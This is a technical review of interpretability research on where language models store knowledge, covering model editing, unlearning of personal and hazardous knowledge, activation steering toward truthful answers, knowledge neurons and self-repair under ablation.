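| Model | Measure | Random layers | Layer from tracing | Layer from gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Rewriting | 85.4 | 96.7 | 98.5 |
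| GPT-2 XL | Locality | 97.0 | 96.1 | 95.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Rewriting | 95.8 | 95.9 | 96.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Locality | 98.9 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Gemma3-12B | Rewriting | 82.0 | 85.8 | 95.4 |
| Gemma3-12B | Locality | 79.9 | 94.2 | 77.4 |

Choosing a fixed layer by average tracing worked better than choosing one at random in GPT-2 XL. In LLaMA2-7B, the choice hardly mattered. In Gemma3-12B, the gradient method improved rewriting by almost 10 points over tracing but lowered locality by 17, which many people editing a model would consider a bad trade. On another dataset, WikiRecent, the two methods' rewriting scores were within about a point of each other in all three models.

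Locality alone is a poor guide to which layer to edit. In GPT-2 XL, the last layer had the best locality on all five datasets, probably because an edit there changes almost nothing.

The gradient method's clearest advantage is speed. In GPT-2 XL it was 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer, whereas tracing was sometimes as slow as the full search. Park and Jo skipped the prediction step and tried every four-layer window on 500 facts, keeping the one that best produced the new answers on both the original prompts and paraphrases. When tracing takes as long as such a search, someone editing a model has little reason to prefer tracing, because the search measures editing success directly.

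## Whether locating knowledge helps to remove it

An edit may override a fact but leave it in the model's weights. Unlearning, the task of making a model lose personal data or hazardous knowledge, requires more than that. It starts with a trained model, a forget set of material the model should lose and a retain set of material it should keep. Ideally, the result behaves like a model that never trained on the forget set, so the knowledge should stay gone when someone rewords the question or trains the model a little further.

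Many unlearning methods seem to hide knowledge instead of removing it. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) found parameter vectors that encode particular concepts in two open models and checked what unlearning did to them. Existing methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect while the model ran. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attacks designed to extract it. This suggests that locating knowledge helps to remove it, even if it helps little with editing.

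### Where a model looks a fact up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that causal tracing finds the wrong stage of recall. In their account, early MLPs look up facts about a subject, such as an athlete's sport, and add them to the residual stream. Later attention heads and MLPs extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Methods that score components by their effect on the output tend to give higher scores to the extraction stage. Changing that stage leaves the sport in the residual stream, so a differently worded question might still elicit it.

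They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They chose components in several ways, then fine-tuned only those to remove certain facts while keeping others. To find the lookup layers for sports facts, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport and took the layers where accuracy rose quickly, roughly layers 2 to 8. The facts in CounterFact were too varied for a probe, so they used path patching, which changes a component's influence along a single route through the network, to find the MLPs that feed the extraction stage.

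In one experiment, researchers tried to remove a language model's knowledge of which sport each basketball player in the dataset plays. The table shows the percentage of correct answers afterwards. Attribution patching is a fast approximation of activation patching.

| Components trained | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes |
|---|---|---|---|
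| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 |
| From causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 |
| From attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 |
| Random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 |

The clearest example of hidden knowledge came from training the components that attribution patching selected. The model never answered correctly on the original prompt, but it was right 77% of the time when the same question came with four options. Training the lookup MLPs avoided this, but training the whole model largely avoided it too. The random components are a poor control because training them didn't remove the facts even from the original prompt. This may be because Guo and colleagues reused settings they had tuned for causal tracing.

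The 11% is also lower than the 25% expected from guessing. All the athletes in the forget set play basketball and none of the others do, so the model could have learned never to answer "basketball".

A second experiment ruled out this shortcut. Guo and colleagues picked 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports and trained the model to give a wrong sport for each. When they edited the lookup MLPs, the new answers carried over to multiple-choice questions more than 40 percentage points better than with any other choice of components. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half these athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the lost information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. Edits to random components, all MLPs or the whole model were nearly as resistant to relearning, so the test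 is stronger evidence against causal tracing than for editing the lookup MLPs. On CounterFact the test was too weak to separate the methods, since no model recovered more than 7%.

Probing gave similar results. After edits guided by tracing, a probe in the early layers could still decode the true sport almost perfectly. Probes recovered the least information about the sport after edits to the lookup MLPs, which is partly expected because Guo and colleagues had chosen those layers based on where probes began to succeed.

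For sports facts, a correlational method identified better layers for removal than causal tracing did. This may be because it was used to find the layers where the sport first becomes decodable instead of the layer where a probe works best. To remove a fact so that rewording the prompt doesn't recover it, you have to stop it from entering the residual stream, and a sharp rise in probe accuracy is evidence of where it enters.

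### Planting knowledge in a known place

Nobody knows exactly where those three models store the sports facts, so a failure to remove a fact could mean either that location doesn't matter or that the method found the wrong location. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) separated these two explanations by putting knowledge in a location they chose.

They worked with value vectors, the columns of the matrix $W$ that ROME edits, which an MLP adds together in different proportions for each input. The knowledge came from TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about authors who don't exist. The experiment had three steps:

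1. Fine-tune the model on the 90% of questions in the retain set.
2. Pick a random 10% of the value vectors and train the model on the forget set, changing only those vectors.
3. Run an unlearning method twice from that point, once changing only the vectors from step 2 and once changing only a different random 10%.

The first run in step 3 stands for perfect localization. If location matters, it should forget more for the same loss of other knowledge.

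Lee and colleagues scored each run by how much of an answer the model could complete by itself. A model that needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer before it can write the rest scores 0.7. They mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions, plotted forgetting against retention and took the area under the curve. With one common unlearning method, the area in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.619 for the planted region and 0.625 for the random one. They compared the regions using four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, and none of the 16 differences was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3).

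They also tried three published methods for choosing which value vectors to change in models that had learned about the authors in the ordinary way. In both models, all three methods gave a worse trade-off than choosing vectors at random.

One possible explanation is that unlearning methods train only on the model's outputs, which many different changes to the weights could produce. In a further test, the MLPs were therefore trained to reproduce the outputs they had before the model learned the forget set. Changing the random region brought the MLPs' outputs about as close to the originals as changing the planted region did.

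These are strong results against the idea that forgetting requires changing particular weights. But in the random run, every weight that had learned the forget set was unchanged, so the other vectors must have cancelled their effect. Removal is supposed to avoid this kind of overriding. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting only through the models' outputs and didn't retrain the models to see whether the knowledge would come back.

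Lee and colleagues' findings are therefore compatible with those of Guo and colleagues, who also found in their editing experiments that the choice of components made little difference on the original prompts. Guo and colleagues did find differences when they used multiple-choice questions and retraining. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that knowledge confined to 10% of the value vectors may behave differently from knowledge that a model learns with all its weights.

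### Do unlearning methods hit the right weights?

To measure how accurately an unlearning method targets knowledge, researchers need to know where the knowledge is. Using a localization method to find it would be circular, because scoring one method against another shows only whether they agree, and both could be wrong. In the diffusion model Dream, for instance, three ways of locating facts agreed almost perfectly but were still a poor guide to editing.

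Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoid the circularity by fixing the location before the model sees the data. They continued pretraining OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups, three for the forget set and three for the retain set, and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights, excluding a few parts such as the last two layers. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models didn't memorise enough.

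They then tested three existing methods. SimNPO trains the whole model against the forget set without locating anything. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change, and AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME and MEMIT, edits early-to-middle MLPs. A fourth method, OracleGrad, could change only the weights where the knowledge had been planted.

Their measure of precision is the chance that a random weight from the planted region shows more sign of the unlearning than a random weight from elsewhere. A score of 0.5 means no targeting at all. These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model, with memory measured as the percentage of answer tokens that the model still got right:

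| Method | Precision | Forget set remembered | Retain set remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 |

No existing method scored above 0.516 in either model for any kind of personal detail. OracleGrad's high score is to be expected, because it couldn't change anything else.

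Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether targeting the right weights makes removal last. They fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and counted how many of 100 removed profiles leaked at least once in 200 attempts. For email addresses, the fewest profiles leaked after OracleGrad. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO was just as resistant to leaks, although it had barely targeted the planted weights. But SimNPO did far more damage. In the larger model, it lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 25 to 31 percentage points, while OracleGrad changed them by no more than 1.5.

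Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. But OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its training objective and in both the number and location of the weights it changes. The experiment needed the control that Lee and colleagues used, the same method restricted to an equal number of random weights. Without that control, it can't rule out that some of OracleGrad's advantage comes from changing fewer weights.

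The planted weights are also unusually hard to find because they are scattered at random across the network, whereas methods such as AlphaEdit work on whole matrices. Boglioni and colleagues found that AlphaEdit and MemFlex were no more precise within the parts they could edit. The researchers didn't run causal tracing on these models, so AlphaEdit's low score isn't a direct test of tracing.

### Circuits that move during training

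Even an accurate location may go out of date once training starts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed the circuits for a range of tasks while they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. A circuit is the set of components and connections that matter most for a task. They used patching to estimate the effect $I$ of every connection and measured how far a circuit had moved between the old weights $\theta$ and the new weights $\theta'$:

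$$\text{distance} = \sum_{i \to j} \left|\, I_{\theta}(i \to j) - I_{\theta'}(i \to j) \,\right|$$

Circuits moved in every task, including on questions that the model had answered perfectly before training. Connections involving attention moved further than those involving MLPs. This could partly be because the formula adds up connections, and a model has many more attention components than MLPs. Comparing tasks avoids this problem. The attention part of the circuit moved 1.65 units for an induction task, which mostly uses attention, but only 1.15 for FEVER, a set of factual claims that relies more on MLPs. The MLP part moved 0.84 units for the induction task and 0.46 for FEVER.

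Chen and colleagues suggest that this explains why localization appears to work in studies of unlearning. Those studies usually remove factual knowledge, which depends on MLPs and stays in roughly the same place during training. Skills that depend on attention move, so localization done before training soon becomes inaccurate. Freezing everything outside the old circuit may also freeze components that the new circuit would have used.

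They tested this by unlearning the induction task and biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They trained either the whole model, the components in the task's circuit, or an equal number of random components. They measured forgetting as the percentage of wrong answers on the unlearned task, and retention as accuracy on a separate set of science questions.

| Task | Components trained | Forgetting | Retention |
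|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Whole model | 68.5 | 46.7 |
| Biology | Random | 71.6 | 44.1 |
| Biology | Circuit | 73.6 | 45.7 |
| Induction | Whole model | 87.3 | 32.4 |
| Induction | Random | 95.2 | 35.9 |
| Induction | Circuit | 95.5 | 36.7 |

The pattern fits their explanation, but the differences are small. Using the circuit instead of random components added 2.0 points of forgetting for biology and 0.3 for induction. For both tasks, most of the improvement over training the whole model came from training fewer components, regardless of which ones. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that guessed would be wrong 75% of the time, which left little room for the circuit to do better. The comparison also covers only one knowledge task and one skill, and Lee and colleagues found no benefit from perfect localization for factual knowledge stored in MLPs.

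Ordinary fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Chen and colleagues trained the 800 components in the circuit for arithmetic, the model did no better than when they trained 800 random ones. The circuit did better only when they enlarged it to between 3,000 and 3,500 components, nearly 80% of the total. They got much better results with the circuit from a model that had already finished the fine-tuning. This supports the idea that the problem was using a circuit located before fine-tuning, but it requires training the model once to find out which components to train. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats evidence about location as one input to the choice of which parameters to update, and examines whether that choice should change later.

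### Training knowledge into one place

Another option is to decide where knowledge will go before the model learns it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, do this with a method called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology, namely one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 4,096 MLP units. Training then followed three rules:

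- Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved parameters.
- For a random 10% of other articles, the reserved parameters were zero, so the rest of the model learned to work without them.
- The remaining articles changed everything, as in normal training.

After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved parameters to zero. They then retrained the model on a mixture of biology and other articles, and counted the steps until it predicted biology text as well as a model with nothing removed.

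| How they removed biology | Steps to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after normal training | 50 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
| SGTM | 350 |

RMU is a standard unlearning method that pushes the model's activations on forget-set text in a random direction. The comparison with leaving out articles is more informative, because unlearning aims to produce a model like one that has never read about biology. By this measure, SGTM matched the stricter filter. Shilov and colleagues considered whether the SGTM model relearned slowly because it was slightly worse overall. They compared it with a filtered model that they had stopped training early, so that both were equally good on other topics, and the two relearned at similar speeds in the later stages.

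SGTM also works with imperfect labels. In a smaller experiment, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved parameters, the model performed only as well on Spanish as a normal model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. Once labelled examples have concentrated Spanish in the reserved parameters, unlabelled ones mostly change those same parameters.

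The method needs about 5% more computing power to reach the same performance on other topics. Shilov and colleagues used models that are tiny by current standards, and measured how well the models predicted text, not what the models could do. They also expect that someone could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt.

SGTM shows that a model can store knowledge where it is easy to remove, but not that ordinary models do. The second rule lets the rest of the network manage without the reserved parameters, and nothing in normal training has the same effect. In an ordinary model, the weights that carry biology may also carry chemistry or grammar. We can't use the gap between 350 steps and 50 to estimate how much better RMU would have done with a perfect map, because the models differed in how they had learned biology as well as in how they lost it.

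Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, came closer to separating these two differences. They trained six models on Wikipedia, using SGTM for the final 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. With more SGTM, the activations for biology articles differed more from those for unrelated topics. They then kept all the parameters and applied three ordinary unlearning methods, which were not given the location of the biology knowledge. For the same amount of forgetting, the models with the best-separated biology lost about four times less other knowledge under two of the methods and about 1.3 times less under the third, where the difference was within the margin of error.

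Unlearning therefore became less damaging even though the methods had no information about where the knowledge was stored. Wybitul and colleagues note that SGTM may have changed other properties of the models. Still, their result suggests that knowledge in an ordinary model is hard to remove partly because it shares structure with knowledge worth keeping, which better localization wouldn't change. Boglioni and colleagues similarly suggest confining sensitive data to chosen parameters from the start, since a normally trained model may not store it in one place.

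## What a successful edit shows about location

Researchers rarely choose where a model stores something, so they often check a claimed location by editing the model there and seeing whether its behaviour changes as expected. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, conclude that a successful edit by itself provides little or no evidence that the claim is right.

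### The missing premise

The usual argument has three steps:

1. A heuristic, such as the accuracy of a probe, picks out a site in the model.
2. Changing that site changes the behaviour in the way one would expect if the site were responsible for it.
3. Therefore, the site is responsible for the behaviour.

The first two steps show only that editing that site can change the behaviour. The conclusion also requires that the same sort of change would work less well elsewhere. In the toy network, for example, reversing the sign of $c$ flips every answer, but so does reversing the sign of $a$, the component that carries the answer. As Hase and colleagues point out, a successful edit doesn't show that a site is necessary or that it is the best one to edit.

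The strength of the evidence depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{edit works} \mid \text{site is responsible})}{P(\text{edit works} \mid \text{site is not responsible})}$$

If edits usually fail at sites that aren't responsible for the behaviour, the ratio is large and a successful edit is good evidence about location. If edits work almost anywhere, the ratio is close to 1 and a success is uninformative, however much the behaviour changes. The denominator is the success rate at sites that aren't responsible, so researchers have to try the edit at other sites to estimate it.

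### Steering a model towards the truth

Wang and Veitch tested the argument on a well-known steering method. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, wanted models to give more truthful answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you walk under a ladder. They worked mainly with LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, or 1,024 heads in total. Their method works as follows:

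1. Run the model on questions paired with true and false answers. For each head, train a probe on its output at the last token to tell the true answers from the false ones.
2. Keep the heads with the most accurate probes. The best probe was 83.3% accurate, while many were no better than guessing.
3. While the model writes an answer, shift the output of each of these heads towards its average for true answers and away from its average for false ones.

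If $x_h$ is the output of head $h$, $\theta_h$ the direction between the two averages and $\sigma_h$ the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction, the shift is

$$x_h' = x_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. After trying a range of settings, Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and a strength of 15 standard deviations.

A model can be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment". They therefore multiplied the share of answers that were true by the share that were informative. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, the method raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1%. In LLaMA-7B itself, they compared several interventions, each at its best strength:

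| Intervention | True × informative (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5 |
| Chosen heads, random direction | 31.2 |
| Chosen heads, the probe's own direction | 34.8 |
| Chosen heads, difference between averages | 42.3 |
| All heads | 35.4 |

The probe's direction separates true answers from false ones better than the difference between averages, but it was less effective for steering. Li and colleagues suggest that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful answers. Their controls show that the direction matters, and that steering every head is worse than steering a selection. They didn't test an equal number of random heads, a comparison needed to support a claim about location.

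### The same test at random heads

Wang and Veitch ran that comparison on Alpaca-7B, using 16 heads instead of 48. When they computed the vectors as Li and colleagues had, steering the 16 heads with the best probes gave much higher scores than steering random sets of 16 ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). Steering random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

This may not supply the missing premise, because the same activations determined both which heads to steer and what to add to them. If a head's output barely differs between true and false answers, the difference between its average outputs for the two is mostly noise. Steering that head could fail because the vector is poor, even if a better vector at the same head would work.

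So they searched for the best edit at each set of heads. They paired truthful and untruthful answers to the same question and used gradient descent to find an edit that increased the likelihood of the truthful answer relative to the untruthful one. Their training objective, IPO, sets a target for this increase and penalizes overshooting it, which helps limit changes to the rest of the model's behaviour.

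The original method adds a constant vector to a layer's output, whereas the optimized edit adds

$$(a^\top o)\,W b$$

Here $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and $W$ is the matrix through which they write to the residual stream. Training finds $a$ and $b$. Wang and Veitch fixed $b$ at zero for every head outside the chosen set, so the edit could write only through the chosen heads. The factor $a^\top o$ adjusts the edit's strength at each token.

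When the edit could use every head, the model's answers were almost as truthful and informative as possible. Editing only the 16 heads with the best probes worked about as well, but in many cases editing 16 random heads did too, even when they included heads that had seemed useless with the original vectors.

Sixteen heads might give an edit too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch picked 24 single heads at random and optimized an edit for each. Five matched the best result, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

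The single-head result helps explain the result for sets of 16. If about a fifth of heads are good enough on their own, and including other heads does no harm, a random set of 16 has a 98% chance of containing at least one good head, so success with 16 heads is almost no evidence about location. Success with a single head is slightly better evidence. Because 19 of the 24 heads fell short, success could be up to five times as likely at a responsible head as at a random one. But a fifth of 1,024 heads is about 200, so finding one that works gives little reason to think the model normally relies on it.

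The experiment doesn't show that probe accuracy is useless for choosing heads, because heads with very accurate probes are rare and a random sample of 24 would contain few, if any. Finding out whether edits at those heads succeed more often than one time in five would require optimizing them one head at a time.

The single-head edits are also less local than they sound. Each edit writes through one head, but its strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. Training can adjust 4,096 numbers that determine the strength and only 128 that determine what the edit writes. If another head in the layer carries information about truth, the edit can use it. Wang and Veitch mention that one could use a constant strength instead, which would be a stricter test. Their evidence comes from one model and one benchmark.

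The heads with the best probes kept a small advantage on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which checks whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than false ones. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may affect what the model "knows" rather than what it writes, though they caution that this isn't rigorous evidence. The advantage is plausible because the probes used to pick these heads were also trained on ready-made answers rather than the model's own.

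A similar problem arises when researchers treat a steering direction as the model's own representation of a trait. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves that many directions can have the same effect. For a small change $v$ to the activations, the output scores change by approximately $Jv$, where $J$ is a matrix of derivatives. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect, so we can't tell from behaviour alone which one the model uses.

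The experiments are less convincing than the proof. One added random vectors of length 1 to steering vectors of unreported length, so the additions may have been too small to matter. In another, two sentiment vectors that pointed in largely opposite directions had similar effects, which could just mean that neither did much.

### Revealing a behaviour or installing one

A defender of the original method could reply that gradient descent may create a new mechanism for truthful answers at a head that normally has no role in producing them. In that case, the edit's success doesn't show how the unedited model works, and it isn't evidence that the probes picked the wrong heads.

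Small edits can have large effects. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained just 13 numbers with reinforcement learning and brought a Qwen2.5 model with 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K. Their result concerns the size of an edit, not its location, but it suggests that a narrow edit can work even if it isn't made where an ability resides.

However, the same objection applies to the original vectors. A shift of 15 standard deviations takes a head's output far outside its normal range, so it could also install a behaviour instead of revealing one. If the defender rejects optimized edits for this reason, the rise in Alpaca's score is also weak evidence about location.

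*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) provides direct evidence that steering can work in this unnatural way. The researchers steered with function vectors, which are the summed outputs of function-vector heads. One vector made Qwen put verbs into the past tense, and another made Llama translate from English to Spanish. To find the natural change, they compared the model's activations on prompts with correct examples and prompts with shuffled ones.

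The effective steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shrank them to natural size, they had almost no effect. Copying in the complete activation from the correct prompt at the same layer produced less than 2% of the effect of copying it in at that layer and all later ones. Full-strength steering produced 54% of that effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. Shih and colleagues chose the two settings because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how common this pattern is.

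Shih and colleagues also describe an edit that does seem to change a value the model uses. They fine-tuned a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one, including a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then changed the model's internal representation of this bit at one step without changing the written text. If the model uses the bit, it should apply the next move to the edited value. It did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match.

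An edit that only pushed the model towards a particular answer wouldn't follow the moves in this way. A function vector for the first version of the task also produced the intended next state 64% of the time, but at most about 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that carried the bit. The two edits would look much alike if judged only by success on the task. This test requires a known rule for what should follow from the edited value, and nobody has such a rule for truthfulness.

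Optimization can't install every behaviour. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a model with 3 million parameters to solve arithmetic puzzles by trying operations and backtracking from dead ends. Late in an attempt, probes predicted well whether the final answer would be right. But none of the directions they steered along consistently improved the model's reasoning, including vectors they had optimized to make correct answers more likely.

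This may be because Alpaca already had many of the TruthfulQA answers stored and the edit only had to make it more likely to give them, whereas solving puzzles better requires different choices at each step. Nwadike and colleagues also optimized a fixed vector, while the edits in Alpaca could vary in strength from token to token. So a successful optimized edit does show that the model could easily be made to produce the behaviour by editing that site.

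### Knowledge neurons

An earlier and influential claim about facts rested on the same kind of argument. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a handful of MLP neurons in BERT express each fact. They gave BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored each neuron by raising its activation gradually from zero to its actual value $\bar w$ and adding up the gradient of the correct answer's probability $P$ along the way:

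$$\text{score} = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha = P(\bar w) - P(0)$$

The last step follows from basic calculus. Defined this way, the score is the probability the correct answer would lose if someone zeroed only that neuron.

For each fact, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly on most rewordings of the prompt. This left about four neurons per fact, out of nearly 37,000, mostly in the top layers. Two facts of different kinds, such as a capital city and a person's occupation, shared almost no neurons.

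They then tested the neurons by editing them to rewrite a fact. They subtracted the old answer's embedding from each neuron's value vector and added eight times the new answer's embedding.

| Test | Knowledge neurons | Comparison neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero: change in the correct answer's probability | −29.0% | −1.5% (most active) |
| Double: change in the correct answer's probability | +31.2% | −1.3% (most active) |
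| Rewrite: new answer becomes the top prediction | 34.4% | 0.0% (random) |

The zeroing result is close to circular, because the score already measures the effect of zeroing a neuron. The comparison still shows that highly active neurons can be unimportant for a fact.

The rewriting test is better evidence because it compares different sites. But Dai and colleagues made the same fixed edit at every site. An MLP multiplies each value vector by its neuron's activation, so if a random neuron is barely active on the prompt, rewriting its value vector changes almost nothing. An edit optimized for the random neurons might have worked much better, as optimized edits did at random heads in Alpaca.

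Two groups have also cited successful edits as evidence that facts are stored in different locations. Dai and colleagues found most of the neurons they linked to facts in BERT's top layers, at the position of the missing word. Meng and colleagues favoured the early and middle layers of GPT models, at the last token of the subject. Both claims could be right, since the models differ.

### Neurons for grammar

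Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. They used sentences from BLiMP in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun. The search found one neuron in BERT for the plural words and another for the singular ones. It found the plural neuron for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun, and never for the singular words.

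Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including words such as "both" and "several" that hadn't been part of the search. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that can go with a singular noun but usually goes with a plural one. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

These grammar neurons were in the same layers as the neurons for facts, and the search singled them out about as clearly. Changing them shifted probabilities but rarely changed the model's choice. In the tests that Niu and colleagues highlight, accuracy fell by at most 5.2 percentage points. They cite similarly limited results for facts from other researchers, whose edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

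Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, which succeeds far more often on the prompt it edits. After they changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After they changed who treats a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

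The same search also finds a few influential neurons for grammar, so finding them for a fact doesn't show that the model has a special store for facts. Facts could still depend on those neurons, since a model could use its MLPs for both. Niu and colleagues didn't compare edits at other candidate sites, so their work challenges the description of what the neurons hold more than the claim about where facts are stored.

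The failed generalizations are also compatible with the model storing facts. A model might store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" separately from "Ottawa is the capital of Canada", so editing one would not change the other. ROME also ties each edit to the model's representation of the subject, and the model may represent "toothache" and "tooth pain" differently. The failures show that the edit didn't change everything a person would count as the same piece of knowledge.

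Other work questions whether each fact has its own small, fixed set of neurons. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) reports that many facts don't, and proposes that the neurons involved depend on the query as well as the fact. In *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), Chen, Cao and colleagues found that ablating SAE features in two Gemma 2 models lowered the probability of correct answers about 1.9 times as much as ablating knowledge neurons. The comparison favours the features because they came from the residual stream, which includes the output of every earlier layer. Features from the MLPs alone also had a larger effect than the neurons, but a smaller one than the residual-stream features.

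In the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, the method seems to pick out neurons that have little to do with particular facts. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applied it to 20 prompts and found many of the same neurons for nearly all of them. Zeroing the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each prompt raised the correct answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average. A high positive score should mean zeroing a neuron lowers this probability, so either the neurons interact strongly or the replication ranked them differently. Balogh thinks these neurons adjust predictions in general, and leaves open whether the same is true in BERT.

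## How ablation can understate a component's role

Removing a component that contributes a great deal to a behaviour may barely change the output. One reason is self-repair, in which later components change their own contributions after an ablation and make up some of the loss. A successful edit can instead overstate a component's role, because an edit can succeed at a component that has little to do with the behaviour.

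### Direct and total effects

Suppose component A adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later component B subtracts two thirds of whatever A adds. The score is 3 − 2 = 1. If A is ablated, B has nothing to subtract and the score is 0. The ablation lowers the score by only 1, although A was adding 3.

A's direct effect is 3. The experimenter could measure it by ablating A while holding B at −2, which would take the score from 1 to −2. A's total effect is 1, the change in the score after B has responded to the ablation, and the difference of 2 is self-repair. The total effect measures what the model would lose without A, while the direct effect measures how much A contributes in the intact model.

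Researchers can estimate direct effects in a transformer without ablating anything. The residual stream is a sum, so they multiply one component's output by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits, the raw scores of the possible next tokens. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

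where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit after an ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is ablated and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

A backup component can produce the same direct and total effects. Suppose C adds nothing while A is working and adds 2 when A is missing. Ablating A then lowers the score from 3 to 2, so A again has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of 1. B, by contrast, was cancelling part of A's contribution even before the ablation. An experimenter who measures only the output before and after the ablation can't tell these cases apart.

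### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found backup attention heads while mapping a circuit in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". On average, it gave the correct name a logit 3.56 higher than the other name. Three heads, which the researchers called name movers, attended to the correct name and copied it to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, others that normally did little on this task began copying the name instead. They also found two negative name movers, which lowered the logit of the name they attended to.

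*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what the negative heads do. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. A negative head attends to the "love" in the prompt and lowers its score as the next word, which makes "war" more likely. In the name task, ablating the name movers leaves these heads with less to suppress, and this reduced suppression accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The name movers' output also makes the backup heads attend less to the names, so after the ablation the backup heads attend to the names more and copy them.

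Backup heads are hard to find by ablating one head at a time. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, a known backup ranked above another head about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Scoring the heads with the name movers removed raised this to 94%.

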